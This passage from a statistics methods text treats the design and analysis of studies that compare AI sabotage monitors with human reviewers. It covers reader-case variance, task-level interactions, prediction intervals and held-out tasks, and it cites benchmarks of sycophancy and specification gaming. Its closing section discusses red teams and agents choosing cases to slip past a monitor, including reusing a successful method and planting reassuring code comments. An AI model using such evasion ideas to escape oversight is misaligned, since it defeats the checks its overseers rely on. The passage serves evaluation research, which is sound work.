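| Readers | Cases | Hours per reader | Total reading hours | Total with labelling |
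|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,280 |
| 5 | 213 | 178 | 888 | 1,527 |
| 6 | 170 | 142 | 850 | 1,360 |
| 7 | 148 | 123 | 863 | 1,307 |
| 8 | 134 | 112 | 893 | 1,295 |
| 10 | 119 | 99 | 992 | 1,349 |

A study with six readers takes the least reading time, but one with eight takes the least total time when labelling is included. Using four readers takes far more time than using five, because the study needs many more cases to compensate for having one fewer reader. The differences between six and ten readers are small, so a company could reasonably choose ten to reduce each reader's workload and better estimate how much readers vary.

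Giving each of eight readers a separate set of 71 cases takes only 473 hours of reading, or 59 per person. Labelling the 568 cases at three hours each brings the total to 2,177 hours. This design takes fewer total hours than the crossed one with eight readers if building and labelling a case takes less than about an hour, which is plausible when a language model inserts the sabotage and a person only checks it.

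When nine people are compared with one monitor, separate sets of cases save much more reading time. With the variance components from radiology, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 2,700 hours of reading in the crossed design and about 590 with separate sets. Separate sets take less total time, including labelling, until labelling takes about three hours per case.

Researchers with a fixed budget can calculate the smallest gain their study is likely to detect. For example, 300 hours is enough for 720 readings, which would let six reviewers judge 60 transcripts with and without a monitor. If the variances match those in the aorta study, this design has 80% power to detect a gain of 0.076. A gain of 0.03 might be enough for the company to adopt the monitor, but the study would have only a 20% chance of detecting a gain that small.

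## Generalizing to reviewers and tasks outside the study

A company that has run an MRMC study will want to apply the result to reviewers it hasn't hired and agents it hasn't built. An analysis that treats both readers and cases as random supports claims only about the populations that the two samples could plausibly have come from. Suppose twelve security engineers read transcripts of one coding agent, and the experimenters planted a password theft in some of them. The error bar then covers similar engineers reading similar transcripts, but not customer-service staff, a new agent that works differently, or a kind of sabotage that nobody planted. The data contain no information about those, so no formula can work out how much wider the error bar would need to be to cover them.

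Researchers seldom choose reviewers or cases at random, so a study's result generalizes only as far as its reviewers and cases resemble those the result is meant to cover.

### Paid testers in place of engineers

Strictly, the 13.6% blocking rate in Anthropic's auto-mode experiment applies only to the kind of paid testers a research vendor would recruit, working on code that isn't theirs. Professional engineers may know more than these testers, and they have their own files to lose.

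Experimenters can correct for the first difference if they recorded each tester's experience. Suppose 18% of the testers were experienced engineers who blocked 30% of the dangerous commands, while the rest blocked 10%. These invented figures average to the observed 13.6%. At a company where 80% of the staff are experienced, we would expect 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Reweighting like this can't correct for the second difference, because no tester had anything at stake. For that, the company could repeat the experiment on some of its own engineers at work. If their true rate were 30%, a sample of 100 would estimate it with a standard error of about 5 points, provided the commands varied enough, which is small enough to tell 30% from 13.6%.

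A difference in skill between a study's reviewers and those outside it matters most when the study compares reviewers against a monitor, because the result depends directly on the reviewers' skill. When a study compares reviewers working with and without a monitor's help, general skill cancels out, and the difference matters only if it affects how much reviewers gain from the help. It often does, since weaker reviewers have more room to improve.

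"Human performance" can refer to very different people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment in planning experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. This baseline is a demanding standard for an AI system, but it overstates what the next expert would achieve. If experts' scores on a task are normally distributed, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. Because the baseline rises with the number of people who try, two studies with equally good experts could report different "expert" levels.

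Outsiders can judge whether a study's reviewers resemble their own staff only if the researchers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and anything in the recruitment likely to bias the sample. Studies of AI oversight could adopt the same list. In the neighbouring field of language processing, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers from 2023 to 2025 described their human evaluations and found important details under-reported, even though it gave credit for any information at all on each point.

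### Planted misbehaviour in place of real incidents

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, with a pessimistic 95% interval from 55% to nearly 100%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode on another set of dangerous coding tasks, each paired with a harmless twin. It blocked the harmful command in 4 of 102 tasks (3.9%, with an exact interval of about 1% to 10%) and blocked the harmless twins equally often. Four other automated approvers were no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

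The two intervals are far apart, but both studies could be correct. Anthropic's experimenters chose clearly dangerous commands, whereas a dangerous command with a harmless twin is hard to recognize by appearance. The classifier may also have changed between the studies. An interval from one set of commands is a poor guide to performance on the other, and real incidents probably include both obvious and disguised commands in unknown proportions.

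*AutoMonitor-Bench* is a larger collection of 3,010 constructed cases, made up of 1,505 requests that each have one misbehaving and one benign response. To obtain many of the misbehaving responses, the researchers added a cue to an ordinary question, such as a user's confident but wrong statement that the answer is D. They labelled the response sycophantic if the model adopted the wrong answer and benign if it didn't. Other cues offered a bonus for finishing today or revealed that the grader would trust the model's own report about its tests.

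Pairing the responses prevents monitors from succeeding by recognizing suspicious topics. The requests come from only about a dozen existing datasets, though, and a few language models wrote the responses to the cued requests. A monitor that does well on all 3,010 cases can recognize how those models respond to those cues, but an agent that finds a loophole without a hint may leave different traces.

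### Tasks as a third level

A *task* is the environment or assignment that a set of related cases comes from, such as migrating a database or fixing bugs in one codebase. Transcripts from one task share files, tools and opportunities for sabotage, so a monitor that interprets database operations correctly will do well on many of the database transcripts.

*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of radiology studies, notes that readings cluster both within cases and within readers. Standard MRMC analysis accounts for both but treats the cases themselves as independent. That is usually reasonable for patients, who have little to do with one another, but it is wrong when a study has hundreds of transcripts from a handful of tasks. Transcripts from the same task are related, so adding more of them can't make up for a shortage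 of different tasks.

Suppose a developer compares a new monitor with an old one on eight tasks. Each task has 25 harmful and 25 benign transcripts, and both monitors are fixed. The AUC differences are invented.

| Task | New monitor's AUC minus old monitor's |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0.16 |
| Writing tests | 0.14 |
| Analysing data | 0.12 |
| Searching the web | 0.08 |
| Answering email | 0.05 |
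| Migrating a database | 0.01 |
| Configuring servers | −0.01 |
| Training a model | −0.07 |

The average difference is 0.06, and the standard deviation across tasks is 0.08. If the AUCs are around 0.83 and the two monitors' errors on the same transcripts have a correlation of 0.5, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each task's difference a standard error of 0.059 from the choice of transcripts. An analysis that treats all 400 transcripts as independent would divide this by √8, giving a standard error of 0.021. The 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.10, with a p-value of 0.004.

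The spread among the tasks gives a larger standard error, 0.08/√8 = 0.028. With eight tasks, the multiple from the t distribution is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.13 and the p-value is 0.07. The first interval is correct for a claim about these eight tasks with new transcripts, but too narrow for a claim about the developer's work in general.

Collecting more transcripts makes the discrepancy worse. The eight differences have a variance of 0.0064, of which about 0.0035 comes from the choice of transcripts. The remaining 0.0029 comes from true differences between tasks and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.054. With ten times as many transcripts per task, the analysis that ignores tasks would give a standard error of about 0.007, while the correct figure would be 0.020, three times as large.

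Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make a related distinction for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider set of questions like them. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes error from sampling the questions, which benchmark accuracy treats as fixed. When the tasks are also treated as a sample, the same distinction applies between performance on the tasks in the study and performance on the wider set of tasks like them.

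### The monitor-by-task interaction

We can write the AUC of monitor i on task t as

AUCᵢₜ = μ + αᵢ + Tₜ + (αT)ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here μ is the overall average and αᵢ is monitor i's general advantage. Tₜ is the *task effect*, which is high for tasks where sabotage is easy for every monitor to spot. The *monitor-by-task interaction*, (αT)ᵢₜ, is high when task t suits monitor i particularly well. εᵢₜ is the error from the choice of transcripts within the task.

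The task effect cancels when both monitors score the same tasks, but the interaction doesn't. With m tasks and n transcripts in each, the variance of the average difference is approximately

(σ²_true + σ²_case/n) / m

where σ²_true is the variance of the true differences between tasks, equal to twice the interaction variance, and σ²_case/n is the error variance of one task's difference. Only more tasks reduce the first term. For that reason, 16 tasks with 25 transcripts each are better than eight tasks with 50 each, though building a new task usually costs more than generating another transcript in an old one.

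The simplest analysis, used above, computes a difference for each task and applies a t test to those differences. It works when the monitors are fixed and the tasks are about equally large. Pooling all 400 transcripts into a single AUC would cause the same problem as pooling scores from different reviewers, because a monitor may score every database transcript high and still rank the transcripts within each task perfectly. If the developer will apply one threshold to every task, the study should also report the pooled AUC.

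A bootstrap can resample whole tasks, keeping all the transcripts of each task it draws. For studies with a panel, it has to resample the reviewers too. With few tasks, bootstrap intervals are too narrow because the method doesn't account for how imprecisely a few tasks estimate the spread of the differences. On the eight differences above, it gives a standard error of 0.026 and an interval of about 0.01 to 0.11, which wrongly suggests a significant difference.

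The analyst can also keep the usual test for comparing a monitor with a panel, but leave out one task at a time in the jackknife instead of one transcript. With m tasks, the factor in the covariance formula becomes (m − 1)/m, and Cov2 then includes the error that reviewers share because they read the same tasks. The test treats its covariances as known, so it makes sense to cap the degrees of freedom at m − 1.

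### Hierarchical models

A mixed model with a random task effect and a random monitor-by-task interaction estimates all the components together and can handle tasks of different sizes. Bayesian versions add a prior distribution for each component. *Time for a change* (2016) is a tutorial on using such methods to compare machine-learning classifiers across many datasets. It models the differences between classifiers on separate datasets as draws from a common distribution that tolerates a few outliers.

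The UK AI Security Institute released software for this kind of analysis in 2025. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *HiBayES* that "flat" models, which ignore the grouping of questions into subdomains and domains, tend to overestimate effects and give overconfident conclusions. Their hierarchical models use *partial pooling*, so the estimate for each group also draws on results from the others. They particularly recommend this approach for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

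Partial pooling moves each task's estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. In the example, true differences account for about 46% of the variance among the eight results. The estimate for training a model therefore moves from −0.07 to 0.06 + 0.46 × (−0.13), which is almost zero. For fixing bugs, the estimate falls from 0.16 to about 0.11. If the eight tasks are a sample from one population, these estimates are on average closer to the truth than the raw ones.

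That assumption is somewhat doubtful in safety work. If training a model is unlike the other seven tasks, and the new monitor really is worse there, pooling hides much of the problem. The 46% is also very uncertain. With eight tasks, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of true differences runs from zero to about 0.15, so a Bayesian analysis will depend noticeably on the prior. Researchers should publish the raw result for each task beside the pooled one.

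### The average task and the next task

The interval from −0.01 to 0.13 is a *confidence interval* for the average difference over all tasks like these. A developer about to use the monitor on one new task needs a *prediction interval*, which shows where the result for that task is likely to fall. Its standard error combines the spread among tasks with the uncertainty in the average:

0.08 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.085

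Multiplying by 2.36 gives a margin of 0.20, so the prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.26.

| Question | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| The average over these eight tasks, with new transcripts | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| The average over all tasks like these | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| The observed difference on one new task with 50 transcripts | −0.14 to 0.26 |
| The true difference on one new task | about −0.08 to 0.20 |

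The interval in the last row is narrower than the one in the third because it leaves out the error from choosing 50 transcripts in the new task. With 80 tasks and the same average and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink, running from 0.04 to 0.08. The prediction interval for an observed difference would still run from about −0.10 to 0.22. The developer would know the new monitor is better on average but would still have to check it on the next task.

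The same distinction applies to reviewers. As a panel grows, the confidence interval for the average reviewer keeps narrowing, but the prediction interval for the next reviewer narrows only until it matches the true spread among people. The confidence interval is enough for a company with a hundred reviewers, because good and bad reviewers average out, but a team that depends on one person needs the prediction interval, since that person could be much better or worse than average. For example, 28 radiologists reading the same mammograms raised false alarms on between 15% and 66% of them, so their average was of little use for predicting another radiologist's rate.

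Medical researchers report both kinds of interval when they combine studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 MRMC studies in which radiologists worked with and without AI. Across the 23 studies they combined, average sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it. They plotted a 95% confidence region around each average, along with a prediction region where the sensitivity and specificity of future studies would probably fall. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers, and on average about half of their patients had cancer, so even the prediction region applies to small studies with many cancers rather than to ordinary clinics.

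### How much results vary across tasks

Several recent papers have measured this for language models, although mostly in question answering. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on reading questions in several languages. They sampled five answers to each question and resampled the questions. Together, these two sources of variation produced a typical standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.5 points in a model's F1 score for one language. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points. An error bar based only on repeated runs and resampled questions would therefore leave out at least 94% of the variance in the score for a randomly chosen language.

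Some of that variation would cancel in a comparison of models, because a language can be hard for all of them, but much of it remains. Whether Clarus-7B or TowerInstruct-7B was the better model depended on the language. One led by 20 points in Hindi and the other led by 6 points in German, with standard errors below 1.5 points.

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian hierarchical model to divide the variance in scores from seven models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. It analyzes tests of understanding separately from tests of reasoning.

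| Source of variance | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General differences between models | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model-by-language interaction | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Everything else | 12.8% | 31.6% |

If we use only the first two rows and assume normal distributions, we can calculate how often the one of two models that is better overall would also win on a randomly chosen benchmark. It would win about 88% of the time for understanding but only 64% for reasoning, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages are rough because there are only seven models and six reasoning benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average for reasoning is misleading.

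A study of monitors should not reuse these proportions, but the second column is a reason for caution, because detecting sabotage may well resemble reasoning more than recalling facts.

The closest evidence comes from AutoMonitor-Bench, which tested 22 language models on three families of misbehaviour. The models' performance depended heavily on the family.

| Family | Cases | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
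| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Fewest misses, but many false alarms when monitors had to quote evidence |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Many misses, few false alarms |
| Specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in the task) | 876 | Moderate on both, with large differences between models |

Part of this pattern reflects thresholds. Across the 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54). A monitor might separate harmful from benign cases about equally well in both families but have a lower threshold for flagging explicit violations than sycophancy. The benchmark collected only yes-or-no verdicts, so it provides no AUC to test this. Requiring evidence lowered the miss rate for explicit violations but hardly helped with sycophancy, where there is often no single sentence to quote.

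Three families are too few to treat as a sample. With three, a 95% confidence interval based on the t distribution extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, and the prediction interval for a fourth family would be too wide to be useful. Treating the families as fixed and reporting each separately is better. A company that expects mostly specification gaming can then choose its monitor using the results for that family.

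Tasks can also differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. NIST's summary compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task was answering questions about small tables, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. Models answered any given table question more consistently than a given logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

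### Nine datasets and 101 radiologists

Pooling varied studies is another way to cover more of the population. In 2019, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI with 101 radiologists on 2,652 mammography examinations from nine earlier studies. The data came from seven countries and from machines by four manufacturers. The AI had an AUC of 0.840 and the radiologists averaged 0.814. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the AI was non-inferior at a margin of 0.05 but not significantly better.

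No single study could easily have recruited such a range of radiologists and patients. The radiologists made 28,296 readings, about 280 each, whereas a fully crossed design would have required 268,000. A result from nine datasets is also less likely to depend on one hospital's habits or one manufacturer's images. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends diverse test items for a similar reason, because peculiarities shared by the items can distort the result.

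The average doesn't show how much the difference varied between datasets. If the true difference had a standard deviation of 0.04 across hospitals, the prediction interval for a tenth hospital would run from about −0.06 to 0.11, so the AI could be clearly worse there even though it did slightly better on average. Each dataset also had its own radiologists. If the AI's advantage was large in one dataset, the images may have suited the AI or the radiologists may have been weak, and we can't tell which from the average. Individual radiologists also varied. The AI had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101, and the other 39 did at least as well as the AI.

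A quarter of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in screening. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* came closer to real conditions. It applied an AI to 249,402 screenings, nearly all of those done in one Danish region over four years, and 0.8% of them involved cancer. When the AI's threshold was set to match the specificity of the radiologists who read the images first, the AI and those radiologists performed about equally but found different cancers.

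| Cancers | Total found by first readers | Total found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Discovered between screenings | 39 | 117 |
| Both | 1,291 | 1,273 |

The first row favours the radiologists, because a cancer counted as detected at screening only if their double reading had led to its discovery. The sample is so large that the choice of patients adds almost no error to a claim about that region in those years. But the study covers only one region, so the nine smaller datasets may be a better guide for claims about other countries.

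### Held-out tasks and held-out reviewers

Splitting transcripts at random puts transcripts from every task in both the development set and the test set, so developers end up testing a monitor on the same tasks they used to develop it. A monitor that has learned the peculiarities of the database task will do well on the test transcripts from that task, and the test will overstate its performance on new work. Developers can avoid this by *holding out* whole tasks, which means making every choice about the monitor using some of the tasks and testing the finished monitor on the rest. McKenzie and colleagues went further and tested their probes on six datasets that differed in kind from the training texts.

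AutoMonitor-Bench fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code and other safety violations in programming tasks. The model's miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks. After training on a much wider range of misbehaviour, the model still missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning.

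When a study has only eight tasks, developers can test on every task by holding out each in turn and repeating the whole process of choosing and training a monitor on the other seven. This evaluates the procedure for building a monitor, since each round produces a slightly different monitor. The eight results are not quite independent because their training tasks overlap.

When developers have adjusted a monitor to suit particular reviewers, they should also test it with new reviewers. Suppose a team rewrites a monitor's explanations until five engineers understand them and catch more sabotage. Those five have also learned how the monitor tends to fail, so the team should measure the gain with engineers and tasks that weren't involved in the rewriting. Similarly, a monitor fine-tuned on one panel's verdicts may agree with that panel's mistakes, so a second panel is a fairer comparison.

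Holding out a task tests a monitor only on the kinds of task the developers thought to collect. For example, if a study has eight tasks and they all involve programming, the held-out task does too.

### Cases chosen to defeat the monitor

Everything so far assumes that cases arise without regard to the monitor. An attacker, or an agent that wants to avoid detection, looks for cases that the monitor will miss. These cases are not a random sample from any population, because they depend on who is searching, how long the search lasts and what the searcher knows about the monitor.

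Suppose a red team, hired to attack the monitor, makes 500 attempts and ten get through. The 98% catch rate describes that team's attempts, and a confidence interval around it describes further attempts by the same methods. The catch rate is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who discovers one of the ten successful methods can use it repeatedly, and the catch rate may then be close to zero. Even an attacker who learns nothing, and whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts if failures carry no penalty.

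Red-team results are more informative when the red team is the unit of analysis. For example, eight teams could each have the same access to the monitor and 40 hours to get a harmful action past it. The share that succeed estimates the success rate for similar teams with the same time and access. If none succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that rate is still 31%. The estimate also doesn't cover a better-informed attacker with a month to work. The report should therefore state the attackers' skill, time, number of attempts and access to the monitor's prompt or scores.

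Adversarial cases can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of harmful transcripts and make independent mistakes. If the experimenters keep only the transcripts that the first monitor missed, its catch rate on them is zero, while the second still catches 80%. A human panel with the same overall catch rate and independent mistakes would have the same misleading advantage. For a fair comparison, the red team has to attack the monitor and the people separately, with the same budget for each. People may, for example, be fooled by a reassuring comment in the code that a monitor would ignore.
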